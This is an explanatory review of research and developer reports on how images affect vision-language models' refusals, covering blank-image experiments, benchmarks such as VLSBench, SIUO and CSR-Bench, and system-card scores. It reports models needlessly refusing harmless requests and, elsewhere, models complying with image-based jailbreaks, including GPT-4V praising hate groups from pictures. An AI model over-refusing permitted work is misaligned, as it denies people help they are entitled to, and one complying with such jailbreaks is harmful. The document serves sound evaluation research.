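
Another test used a refusal signal, a direction learned from typed requests, much like the one D'Incà and colleagues used. The team read this signal at the last position of the input, before the model wrote anything. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the change in the signal predicted 56% of the extra refusals the image caused. In LLaVA Clean, it predicted 81% of the drop in refusals, and in MiMo-VL, it predicted a drop about twice as large as the actual one.

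In Kimi-VL-Instruct and LLaVA Mixed, the signal hardly changed, although refusals of harmless requests rose by 19 and 15 points. These two models may refuse through some other mechanism. Or they may sometimes have declined because the picture did not contain an answer, as may also have happened in the ten-model test.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The team measured the average change that the blank image makes to the model's state at the last input position. Adding that change when the model processed requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65 of 100 harmless requests. Subtracting it when the image was present lowered refusals from 81 to 64. A random change of the same size had no clear effect in either case. Altering this one position therefore added or removed about half of the image's effect, which supports the view that the image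 acts largely on the final decision to refuse or answer.

### How much refusal depends on the text

Zhang and colleagues reject Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image", but they leave out the start of the quoted sentence, which limits the claim to a set of harmful requests that most models already refuse. By contrast, the harmless half of the blank-image set consists of borderline requests that several models had wrongly refused.

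For the models that appear in both studies, the results agree better than the studies' conclusions do. In the ten-model test, a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 85.6% to 95.6% on direct harmful requests and from 6.1% to 15.3% on ordinary, unrelated questions. Applying the formulas above to these rates, without the small correction, gives a shift of +0.58, fairly close to the +0.73 in the blank-image experiment. For Qwen3-VL-8B the two shifts are +0.36 and +0.52, and for Qwen3-VL-32B both are close to zero.

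The same shift looks small in one study and large in the other because the requests lie at different distances from the refusal threshold. Lowering the threshold by half a unit raises the refusal rate from 2% to about 6%, or from 50% to about 69%. Adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 2.0% to 5.3% on ordinary questions and from 50.3% to 77.6% on borderline requests.

The blank-image data also support the word "primarily", which implies that the text affects refusal more than the image does. Sensitivity measures how much the difference between harmful and harmless wording affects a model's refusals, in the same units as the threshold shift. In all 22 settings, sensitivity on typed requests was larger than the shift from the blank image. Sensitivity was 1.53 and the shift 0.73 in Qwen3-VL-2B, and the two were closest in LLaVA Clean, at 1.11 and 0.85. The text has more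 influence than these figures show, because the harmless requests were written to resemble harmful ones.

The wording of a plainly harmful or plainly innocent request usually determines whether the model refuses, but attaching any picture to a borderline request can change the outcome. The evidence therefore contradicts the stronger claim that the image hardly matters.

The blank-image experiment also did not test whether models recognise danger in a picture, because none of its pictures showed any. In recognising such danger, closed image-editing systems resemble the models in the ten-model test. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), GPT and Gemini systems blocked 82% and 87% of openly harmful edits, but only 22% and 24% of neutral edits to harmful images.

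### What is known about closed models

All 17 models in the blank-image experiment are open, and the team ran them without input or output filters. Commercial services often add such filters, which could catch a harmful request even when an image has made the model less likely to refuse it. The filters would not help a user whose harmless request the model refuses.

There is little evidence on closed models. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, a study of attacks, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models as a control, both with no image and with an unrelated, harmless photograph. With the photograph, the rate of harmful answers fell from 1.3% (four answers) to zero in GPT-4o and from 0.6% (two answers) to zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models gave so few harmful answers without an image that the photograph could make them only slightly safer.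 The test also included no harmless requests, which could have shown whether the photograph made the models refuse more readily in general.

The same control suggests that one open model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, became looser with an image. Its harmful answers rose from 8.6% to 10.9% with the photograph, a difference of only about seven answers. But a blank image also lowered the model's refusal rate for direct harmful requests from 79.2% to 71.8% in the ten-model test, and the related GLM-4.6V-Flash became looser with reasoning on.

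Older closed models refused many harmless requests that came with images. *MOSSBench* (2024) reports that the web versions of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 76% and 64% of its benign queries. Without results for the same queries in text-only form, these rates don't show how much the images contributed.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the blank-image experiment or a reply to the accompanying criticism of the ten-model test. Anyone with ordinary access to a closed model could repeat the experiment on it, because the method uses only the model's answers to the same harmful and harmless requests with and without a blank image.

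## Benchmarks in which the text gives the danger away, and benchmarks in which it does not

On several widely used image benchmarks, models given safety training only on typed requests scored about as well as models trained on images and text together, even though text-only training should teach a model little about dangerous pictures. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed this to the typed questions, which already described whatever was dangerous in the picture, so a model could refuse correctly without using the picture.

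### Questions that describe the picture

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a cake covered in peanuts and types, "My friend has a nut allergy. Can I bring her this peanut cake?" A model could give the right warning without the photograph. If the question changes to "Can I bring her this cake?", the model has to see the peanuts in the photograph. A benchmark full of questions like the first one mostly tests how a model handles typed text.

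Hu and colleagues measured the leak using a version of Llama Guard that accepts images. It labeled each picture and question together as safe or unsafe, then labeled the question alone.

| Benchmark | Pairs flagged as unsafe (%) | Pairs also flagged from the question alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8 | 54.4 |
| JailbreakV | 65.4 | 65.0 |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| VLSafe | 91.4 | 91.1 |

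In every benchmark, the question alone was enough to identify at least 97% of the flagged pairs. But a classifier that ignored the pictures would produce the same result. The classifier used in the test also failed to flag 69% of the HarmBench pairs, which may include those where only the picture shows the danger. These are good reasons to repeat the test with another judge, as the team did with GPT-4o.

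Results on SafeBench, whose requests come from FigStep, offer some separate support for the diagnosis. Zong and colleagues found that a LLaVA model with text-only safety training still answered 87% of FigStep requests when the harmful words appeared only in the image. In the version that Hu and colleagues describe, the typed question repeats those words, and LLaVA with text-only training responded safely 96.4% of the time. This difference is what we would expect if the typed question gave the danger away, although the training data also differed.

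### Scores with and without the leak

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench by first having language models write harmful questions about pictures, starting either from a list of risky objects and situations or from existing images. GPT-4o then reworded each question to hide the danger, and discarded versions that still revealed it or had lost their meaning. An image generator made pictures for the questions that had none, and another model checked these pictures against their descriptions. GPT-4o and the team then did a final round of filtering, which left 2,241 question-image pairs.

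The rewording did not remove every leak. One mild item pairs an image of a child with a kitchen mixer and a question about how to stage a realistic scene in which the child accidentally drops the mixer. The question still mentions the child, the mixer and the accident.

The table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after different kinds of safety training. On VLSBench, both refusals and answers with a suitable warning count as safe.

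| Model and safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, none added | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, text only | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, images and text | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, preferences on images and text | 96.6 | 99.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, none added | 87.2 | 77.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, text only | 98.8 | 99.9 | 67.4 |
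| Qwen2-VL 7B, images and text | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.4 |

On the two older benchmarks, all the training methods looked about equally good. On VLSBench, multimodal training was clearly better for LLaVA, especially preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Released models also did poorly. GPT-4o scored 21.4%, and about a quarter of its safe answers were refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 49.8%, and almost all of its safe answers were warnings.

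The size of the drop from the older benchmarks to VLSBench is less certain, because Llama Guard judged the answers on the older benchmarks and GPT-4o judged those on VLSBench. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem.

Even on VLSBench, how far text-only training falls short of multimodal training depends on the model. Text-only training gave Qwen2-VL 83% of the improvement that multimodal training did. A model with better vision may be able to apply refusals learned from text to images, which would fit the results of D'Incà and colleagues. The training sets also differed in content and size, so the gap between the methods does not measure the effect of adding images alone.

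On a sample of 500 items, an instruction to be careful raised LLaVA's score from 6.6% to 44.5%, more than any of the training methods achieved. But VLSBench has no harmless pairs, so it can't measure how often the same instruction would produce needless warnings. Multimodal training lowered Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a general test of visual ability, from 53.8 to 30.3.

When Hu and colleagues removed the pictures from 200 items, Qwen2-VL's safe answers rose from 16.0% to 29.5%, mainly because refusals rose from 1.0% to 19.5%. The text of some questions may have been enough to trigger a refusal, or the model may have refused because there was no picture to discuss. Either way, a safe answer to the full item does not prove that the model used the picture.

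### When both halves are harmless

Many VLSBench pictures show something dangerous, such as a weapon. In compositional risk, the picture and the text are each harmless, and the danger arises only when they are read together, as with the cake photograph and the question about an allergic friend.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIUO, a benchmark in which every item pairs a text and an image that are each safe alone but unsafe together. In one mild item, a student who has finished their exams wants to sing to share the joy, and the photograph shows a library. More serious items cover subjects including self-harm, crime and privacy.

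Items whose text does not give the danger away are hard to write. The team wrote 167 by hand. With help from GPT-4o, it also generated 1,019 questions from 2,000 images but kept 102. To pass the checks, the text had to be safe alone and could not repeat what the picture showed, and the two together had to be enough to reveal the danger. Content filters from Microsoft and Google rated about 95% of the benchmark's inputs as safe.

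Human raters judged 15 models' answers to the 167 handwritten items. GPT-4V did best, with 53.3% safe answers, followed by Gemini 1.5 at 52.1% and GPT-4o at 50.9%. These three models are within four answers of each other, so their order means little. The paper reports that 13 of the 15 models scored below 50%, but by its own figures 12 did.

The raters also recorded whether each answer was useful. A bare refusal can count as safe but does little to help someone in distress. When answers had to be both safe and useful, GPT-4o scored 46.7% and Gemini 1.5 scored 45.5%. This requirement gives some protection against rewarding blanket refusal. But SIUO has no matching harmless combinations of image and text, so it can't show whether a model would also object to something harmless, such as someone singing in a karaoke bar.

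Gemini 1.5 did much better on the AI-assisted items than on the handwritten ones, with 74.5% safe answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI-assisted items are too easy. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because GPT-4V scored the AI-assisted items and people scored the handwritten ones. GPT-4V and the human judges agreed on safety in 82.4% of cases.

### Fewer needless refusals or safer answers

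CSR-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, includes harmless combinations as well as dangerous ones. Of its 7,405 pairs, 1,087 test compositional danger and 296 test over-refusal. In the over-refusal items, the text may sound alarming while the picture shows that the situation is harmless, for example because the violence takes place in a video game. Another 378 items prompt the model to judge people by their appearance, and the rest test whether misleading text makes the model misdescribe a picture.

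The table shows results for five of the 16 models. The last column is calculated from the first two columns, using the signal detection formula from the blank-image experiment.

| Model | Dangerous pairs handled safely (%) | Harmless pairs answered normally (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 70.3 | 63.1 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 58.9 | 86.9 | 1.35 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2 | 90.0 | 0.93 |
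| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.6 | 74.5 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 93.4 | 1.94 |

Liu and colleagues report a clear trade-off between safety and avoiding needless refusals. Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct was the safest of the 16 models and also answered the fewest harmless requests. Ovis2.5-9B answered the most harmless requests of any open model but was the least safe. The two models' sensitivities are nearly equal, which suggests that they differ mostly in their threshold for refusing. These estimates are rough because the two subsets contain different kinds of request.

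Across all 16 models, however, the correlation between the two scores is only −0.30, and leaving out the two Instruct editions of Qwen3-VL changes it to +0.32. Gemini 3 Pro was second on safety and first on harmless requests, so a model can be safer without refusing more harmless requests. The trade-off is better seen as a trait of some models, particularly ones whose safety training relied on alarming words.

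CSR-Bench's text-only controls, which merge each picture and question into one sentence, may overstate how much images reduce safety. The merged sentence names the one detail that matters, such as "peanut cake" in the allergy example. A photograph may contain dozens of details, and the model has to work out which one is important. A neutral description of the whole picture would be a fairer control, because the model would still have to find the important detail itself.

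Liu and colleagues also point out that building such tests automatically can be circular. If developers use a multimodal model to check whether an item needs both the picture and the text, the result depends on the ability that the item is supposed to test.

### Why danger in text sometimes succeeds more often

In the text-dominant items of *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the question states a harmful request and the picture is harmless. In the image-dominant items, most of the danger is in the picture and the question sounds innocent. Attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time on text-dominant items and 32.25% of the time on image-dominant ones, which seems to contradict much of the evidence so far.

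The benchmark has 100,440 pairs, with each of about 10,000 items produced in ten languages. The averages cover 11 open models. The gap ranged from 32 points in the Qwen2-VL models to none in Llama 3.2.

This comparison doesn't show how an image affects refusals, because every item has an image and the two subsets contain different requests. A control with three of the models is more informative, since it uses the same text-dominant questions and changes only the picture. The table shows average attack success rates in percent.

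| Languages | No image | Random noise | Related harmless picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 19.1 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| Eight other languages | 28.2 | 36.3 | 47.9 |

When the request stayed the same, adding a related picture raised the success rate by about 20 points or more, which agrees with the evidence that images can weaken refusal. An image of noise alone produced a good part of this rise, much as a blank image made some models less likely to refuse in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. These results may overstate the effect of images, because the team had reworded many questions to refer to the picture. Without the picture, a model may have replied that it could not see any image, which would count as safe.

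The low attack success rate on image-dominant items may also reflect a failure to understand the request rather than caution. Attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time when the danger appeared only as a scene, 35.5% when it appeared as rendered text, and 40.1% when the image combined the two. The models probably understood the request better when the image included text. In one example, a model gave a harmful answer in English but misread the Arabic version of the image and gave an irrelevant reply, which was counted as safe.

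The scoring may have lowered the image-dominant rate further. The instructions for the judge, GPT-5, list only the question and the model's answer. For image-dominant items, the question sounds harmless, so a judge that can't see the picture may miss what makes the answer dangerous. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with people on 93.4% of a sample of answers, but they report agreement by language and model, not for each subset.

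The pattern reverses in some of the strongest models, but only in English and Chinese. In those languages, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 3 succeeded 17.6% of the time on text-dominant items and 25.0% on image-dominant ones. In the other languages, text-dominant attacks were still more successful, at 29.8% against 21.9%. Developers seem to have reduced the danger from typed requests mainly in the languages that their safety training covers best, leaving the models more vulnerable to images in those languages.

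### Test questions that models may have seen

If a developer trains a model on a published benchmark, deliberately or because its questions are on the web, the model may do well on those questions without being safer in general. Wang, Tian and colleagues address this in *SDEval* by generating new versions of existing items. Their software rewords questions, alters or redraws pictures, and moves information between the two. A model then checks that the meaning is unchanged.

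On MLLMGuard, a safety benchmark in English and Chinese, every model shown did worse on the new versions. GPT-4o's share of fully satisfactory answers fell from 40.4% to 24.7%, Claude 4 Sonnet's from 56.4% to 51.9%, and LLaVA-1.5 7B's from 18.8% to 14.7%.

Scores may fall on the altered questions in *SDEval* because a model has memorised the originals or because the altered questions are harder. Some of the changes come from known attacks, and others add distracting material, so a model that had never seen the originals might still do worse. Applying the same changes to unpublished questions would help distinguish these explanations, since a much smaller fall in scores would point to memorisation.

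Lingua-SafetyBench, which mixes reworked items from published benchmarks with new ones, shows how difficult it is to diagnose earlier exposure. In English and Chinese, InternVL3.5 gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the text-dominant items derived from VLGuard and 61.0% of the new ones. On image-dominant items the order reversed, with rates of 46.4% for the VLGuard items and 24.0% for the new ones. Differences in difficulty must account for at least some of these gaps, although the text-dominant results alone would look like strong evidence of earlier exposure.

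### Safe answers for the wrong reason

A model can also give a safe answer to an unfamiliar item by luck or by following a crude rule. It might warn about the cake because the word "allergy" always triggers a warning. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested for this with 1,181 scenarios and 2,452 altered versions.

Each of 11 models did three tasks. It first answered the original request normally. It then filled in a report on what mattered in the text and picture, how the two were related, and what the right response would be. Finally, it answered altered versions of the request. Some removed the dangerous evidence, so the model should have become more helpful, while others changed details that should have made no difference.

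GPT-5.4 judged 12,459 records. The decision was correct in 39.6% of them, made up of 29.8% without adequate evidence and 9.8% with it. Only about a quarter of the correct decisions therefore had adequate evidence.

The other three-quarters were not necessarily luck, since a model may respond to the right evidence but describe it badly, particularly in a structured report. A good report may also be a justification made up afterwards. The judge used reference notes instead of the picture, and GPT-5.4 had also helped write those notes. In an audit of 200 records, people agreed with the judge on 92.5% of decisions and 84.3% of the evidence labels.

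The altered versions provide a check that doesn't rely on the model's self-report. Where the original was dangerous and the altered version was safe, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the original danger in 77.9% of cases. It then treated the altered version as safe in 74.9% of those, so it got both right 58% of the time. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision treated the altered version as safe in 96.4% of the cases where it had recognised the danger, but it had recognised only 37.0%, so it got both right 36% of the time. Claude's main weakness was staying cautious after the danger had been removed, while Doubao's was missing the original danger. Refusal rates on the original items alone would have revealed only the missed dangers.

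On average, the models scored about 71 out of 100 for identifying the important text and the important part of the picture, but only 43.6 for explaining how the two were related. In the allergy example, a model with this weakness would notice both the allergy and the peanuts without connecting them.

### How much of the problem training can fix

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) use "cross-modal safety drift" to mean the loss of safety when a picture gives an innocent question a dangerous meaning. They examined 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B, half from VLSBench and half from SIUO. In 37%, the model seemed to miss the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the relevant object or situation but did not treat it as a risk.

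In a pilot test, the model's answers were safe 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the picture. The 53.3% figure matches the model's score on SIUO, so the two rates may come from different requests. The HoliSafe benchmark covers more cases by combining safe and unsafe text with safe and unsafe images. On HoliSafe, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 27% to 33% of prompts with openly harmful text, 57% of prompts that paired harmless text with a harmless image, and 92% of prompts that paired harmless text with a harmful image.

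The team's remedy, SRT, adds a direction to the model's internal state during use and leaves its weights unchanged. The direction starts as the difference between the model's average internal states on two sets of prompts, openly harmful ones that it refuses and dangerous picture-and-text combinations that it answers. It is similar to the text refusal direction that D'Incà and colleagues used. Training then adjusts the direction so that it still promotes refusal of dangerous combinations but changes answers to ordinary visual questions as little as possible.

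The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on SIUO, and the percentage that were both safe and helpful.

| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, with SRT | Safe and helpful, before | Safe and helpful, with SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7 | 19.8 | 38.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.5 | 24.7 | 41.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 23.4 | 33.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.9 | 20.1 | 38.9 | 65.1 |

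Helpful answers also became more common, so the improvement can't be due only to blanket refusal. The improvement also suggests that these models already had much of the knowledge needed to recognise the danger but did not use it. Larger models were not consistently safer, since Qwen3-VL-32B started with more unsafe answers than the 8B model.

SIUO is the best test of the method because it was not used in training. On VLSBench, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe rate fell from 34.1% to 1.5%, but Xiao and colleagues used 300 VLSBench items to train the direction. They also used all of MM-Vet as their harmless examples, so the model's unchanged score on it is weak evidence that the method preserved general ability. The model's scores on two other general benchmarks also changed little.

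Even with SRT, Qwen3-VL-8B still gave harmful answers 64.5% of the time on HoliSafe's combinations of harmless text and harmful images. The team did not test SRT on harmless pairs that look dangerous, like those in CSR-Bench, so its effect on needless refusals is unknown.

### What a sound item and its controls need

A good test item needs near-identical versions that call for different responses. For the allergy example, two pictures and two texts give four combinations.

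| Picture | Text | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut cake | My friend has a nut allergy. Can I bring her this? | Warn |
| Fruit salad without nuts | My friend has a nut allergy. Can I bring her this? | Yes |
| Peanut cake | My friend loves nuts. Can I bring her this? | Yes |
| Fruit salad without nuts | My friend loves nuts. Can I bring her this? | Yes |

Neither the peanut cake nor the allergy calls for a warning on its own, so the model has to connect the two. A model gets three of the four right if it warns whenever the text mentions an allergy, warns whenever it sees peanuts, or always says yes. An average over the four would make these models look better than they are, so a tester should give credit only for getting the whole set right, or report missed dangers and needless warnings separately. *EviSafe*'s altered versions come close to this design. Li and Liu also mention MM-SafetyBench++,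 which pairs unsafe items with minimally edited safe ones.

Further controls can help explain a failure. Asking what is on the cake shows whether the model recognised the peanuts. Replacing the photograph with a neutral written description shows whether it can connect the facts without having to read them from an image. Sending the text with no image, and then with a blank one, separates the effect of the picture's content from the effect of having a picture at all. In both cases, the model should ask what the food is, and the scoring should not count that question as a safety refusal.

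The judge needs the picture or an accurate description of it, and people should check its labels separately for each kind of item. They should also score usefulness separately, because "I can't help with that" is a poor answer even to the allergy question.

Testers also need enough independent items, some of them unpublished. With SIUO's 167 handwritten items, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7.6 percentage points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,070 items. Translations and reworded copies of the same scenario add less information than new scenarios, because a model that misses the danger in one version will often miss it in the others.

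## What developers report about image inputs when they release a model

For closed models, the first public evidence on safety usually comes from the developer, in a document that OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card and Google calls a model card. Some of these documents give one safety score for text-only requests and another for requests with images. The two scores come from tests that nobody has matched for content or difficulty, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of images.

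### GPT-4V and Chameleon

OpenAI's first tests of image inputs were better suited than its current ones to comparing image requests with text requests, because each image request had a typed original. For the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) into screenshots. It also replaced up to two words with pictures in each of its existing text tests on subjects such as self-harm and violence.

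OpenAI published little of what this comparison could have shown. It reports meeting its internal target of a 100% refusal rate on screenshots of a set of requests that the model should refuse, but that figure is for GPT-4V combined with a separate refusal system. OpenAI also added a check that reads and screens the words inside an uploaded image. The 100% figure doesn't show how often the model alone refused, or how many harmless screenshots the full system would have rejected.

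Outside experts found that GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a group or figure when the user supplied a picture and no name. Caution about pictures also left some users without information they wanted. Blind people testing Be My AI, an app that describes photographs, repeatedly asked what the people around them looked like. Such descriptions raise concerns about privacy and bias, so OpenAI was working on a way for the app to describe faces without identifying anyone.

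Meta's *Chameleon* (2024) describes an early-fusion model, trained on text and images together from the start. Crowdworkers wrote about 20,000 prompts meant to provoke unsafe content, some text-only and others combining text with images. Annotators rated 78 answers (0.39%) from the smaller version as unsafe and 19 (0.095%) from the larger one. When Meta's red team probed the larger version in conversation, 7 of 445 answers (1.6%) were unsafe. These rates are low, but they aren't evidence that early fusion makes a model safer, because they pool text-only and mixed prompts and Meta had no late-fusion model with the same safety training for comparison.

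### OpenAI's text and image scores

In August 2026, OpenAI updated two of the models behind ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of answers that did not violate the company's content policies, for typed requests and for requests with images. The table compares Sol with the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, in the four categories that appear in both tests.

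| Category | Text, GPT-5.5 Instant | Text, GPT-5.6 Sol | Images, GPT-5.5 Instant | Images, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.950 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.938 | 0.923 |
| Sexual or erotic content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

Sol scored higher with images than with text in three of the four categories, by as much as 7.2 points for sexual content. But OpenAI built the text test from real conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It describes the image test only as disallowed requests that combine text and images, and does not say whether it chose them for difficulty or matched them to the requests in the text test.

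If the text and image tests differ in difficulty, images can appear to have the opposite of their real effect. Suppose that attaching an image doubles a model's failure rate on every kind of harmful request, from 2% to 4% on ordinary ones and from 8% to 16% on hard ones. A developer who tests hard requests as text and ordinary requests with images will report scores of 0.92 for text and 0.96 for images, so images will seem to halve the failure rate.

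The text scores also seem to come from few conversations. OpenAI doesn't report how many, but all six models' text scores for extremism match multiples of 1/53 after rounding, and their text scores for hate match multiples of 1/57. If the sets contain 53 and 57 conversations, a single conversation changes a score by almost 2 points. Sol's extremism score of 0.906 would then have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, which is larger than the 4.4-point gap between its text and image scores. The image test for hate must be much larger, because one older model scored 0.998, which requires at least 400 graded answers.

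Comparing two models on the same test is more reliable. From GPT-5.5 Instant to Sol, the extremism score fell by 3.7 points on text and 3.2 on images, and OpenAI found neither change statistically significant. Luna's image score fell further, from 0.982 to 0.930. OpenAI calls this a minor regression with low statistical significance, but if the change is real, the share of unsafe answers almost quadrupled, from 1.8% to 7.0%.

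Even these comparisons are biased for text, because a test built around the failures of existing models tends to make those models look worse than a new one, which may fail on different requests.

OpenAI tested the models without the filters it uses in production, so the scores describe the models rather than the ChatGPT service. It also used their lowest reasoning settings, which are the ones most users get. The image table counts irrelevant replies to misread pictures as successes. It includes no harmless requests, so it cannot show whether the models refuse too often.

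### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses image tests that the company introduced with ChatGPT Agent. It reports that Astra generally did better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, except in the hate category, where a drop was not statistically significant. Sol had already scored 0.986 for hate in the August table, which left little room for improvement.

OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refuses fewer legitimate ones, but it doesn't give separate results for images.

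Half of the prompts in each of the card's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Resisting those prompts suggests that Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on. A similar control would be useful for images, but OpenAI does not describe one for the image tests.

### Google's changes from one model to the next

For these tests, Google DeepMind's model cards report how much automated results changed from an earlier model, rather than absolute scores, with separate rows for text and images. The table combines figures from the cards for Gemini 3 Pro (2025), Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026). All changes are in percentage points.

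| Model | Compared with | Text safety | Image safety | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | No change | +0.84 |

In the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, Google labels both safety rows and the refusal row "Lower is better", so a plus in the safety rows means more violations. The signs are easy to misread because Google introduces the figures as increases or decreases "in performance", which suggests that a minus means worse performance. The earlier cards distinguish improvements from regressions only by colour.

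A decrease almost certainly means an improvement in these figures too. In the 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind marks the increase for text as "non-egregious" but adds no such note to the decrease for images, and it says elsewhere that reviewers checked the losses for egregious material. It also concludes that Gemini 3 Pro was safer overall than its predecessor, which would be strange if −10.4 were a loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore became very slightly worse on text and slightly better on images.

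Gemini 3 Pro is the most informative case because its violations fell by 10.4 points on text but rose by 3.1 points on images. The rise may overstate the problem, since Google DeepMind manually reviewed the losses and found that they were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Unjustified refusals also rose, which suggests that text violations fell partly because the model became stricter. Google doesn't report how many of those refusals involved images.

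The size of the change is hard to interpret without a starting rate. A rise of 3.1 percentage points would roughly quadruple a violation rate of 1% but increase a rate of 30% by only about a tenth.

Readers also cannot add up the changes from successive cards to follow a trend, because Google keeps revising its tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of these documents, lists Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May and September 2026, followed by Gemini 4 Argon in October. If each model were a point worse than the last, every card could fairly describe its model as similar to its predecessor, even as the series became noticeably less safe.

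### Anthropic's harmful and harmless requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives no separate score for requests with images in its main harmful-request tests, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The tests in the card's multimodal section measure abilities such as reading charts and using a computer.

Unlike the image tables from OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's results include harmless requests covering the same policy areas and languages as the harmful ones. Through the API, with no system prompt, Opus 5 gave harmless answers to 96.34% of harmful requests and refused 0.09% of harmless ones. On Claude.ai, where the model receives Anthropic's own safety instructions, the figures were 98.54% and 0.47%.

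A reader can put both numbers into the signal detection formulas from the blank-image experiment to roughly separate caution from judgement. Sensitivity is about 4.9 without the instructions and 4.8 with them, while the threshold for refusing falls by about 0.46. The instructions therefore seem to have made the model more cautious without making it better at telling the two kinds of request apart. This is approximate, because a harmless answer is not always a refusal, and the Claude.ai results include only answers written after a thinking step. The same two numbers for requests with images would allow the same calculation for vision.

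### An independent comparison of five models

Outside researchers can run the same tests on several companies' models, which avoids the differences between release documents. In January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*. They used five text benchmarks and four image benchmarks, and the image benchmarks contained 4,852 prompts in total.

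The table shows the average percentage of safe answers. The last two columns show the image average minus the text average, first for all nine benchmarks and then without BBQ and SIUO.

| Model | Text | Images | Difference, all benchmarks | Difference without BBQ and SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59 | 92.14 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06 | 82.53 | −5.5 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19 | 83.32 | +3.1 | −10.6 |
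| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09 | 72.04 | −10.1 | −20.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60 | 67.97 | +1.4 | −4.3 |

With all the benchmarks included, three of the five models look slightly safer with images. Without BBQ and SIUO, four look less safe, and Qwen3-VL changes from a small gain to a loss of more than 10 points.

There are good reasons to set these two benchmarks aside. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias where a correct answer counts as safe, so it does not test whether a model helps with a harmful request. Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on it, which lowered its text average.

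Ma and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL answered 98.2% of items safely on SIUO, the benchmark of compositional risk, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that the 8B and 32B versions did so for only about half. Model size could explain some of this difference, but the judge is a more likely cause. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, which takes only text as input, so it judged the answers without the pictures. Their conclusion that current models handle this kind of risk comparatively well is therefore doubtful. The same weakness may have inflated the scores on the other image benchmarks, which include memes and questions that depend on several pictures.

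Even with two benchmarks removed, the rest are not comparable, because the team filtered only text benchmarks for difficulty. For three of the five text benchmarks, including BBQ, it used an open Qwen model to remove easy prompts, then sampled 100 of those that remained. This made the text prompts harder on average for every model, and perhaps especially for Qwen3-VL, which may share weaknesses with the model used for filtering.

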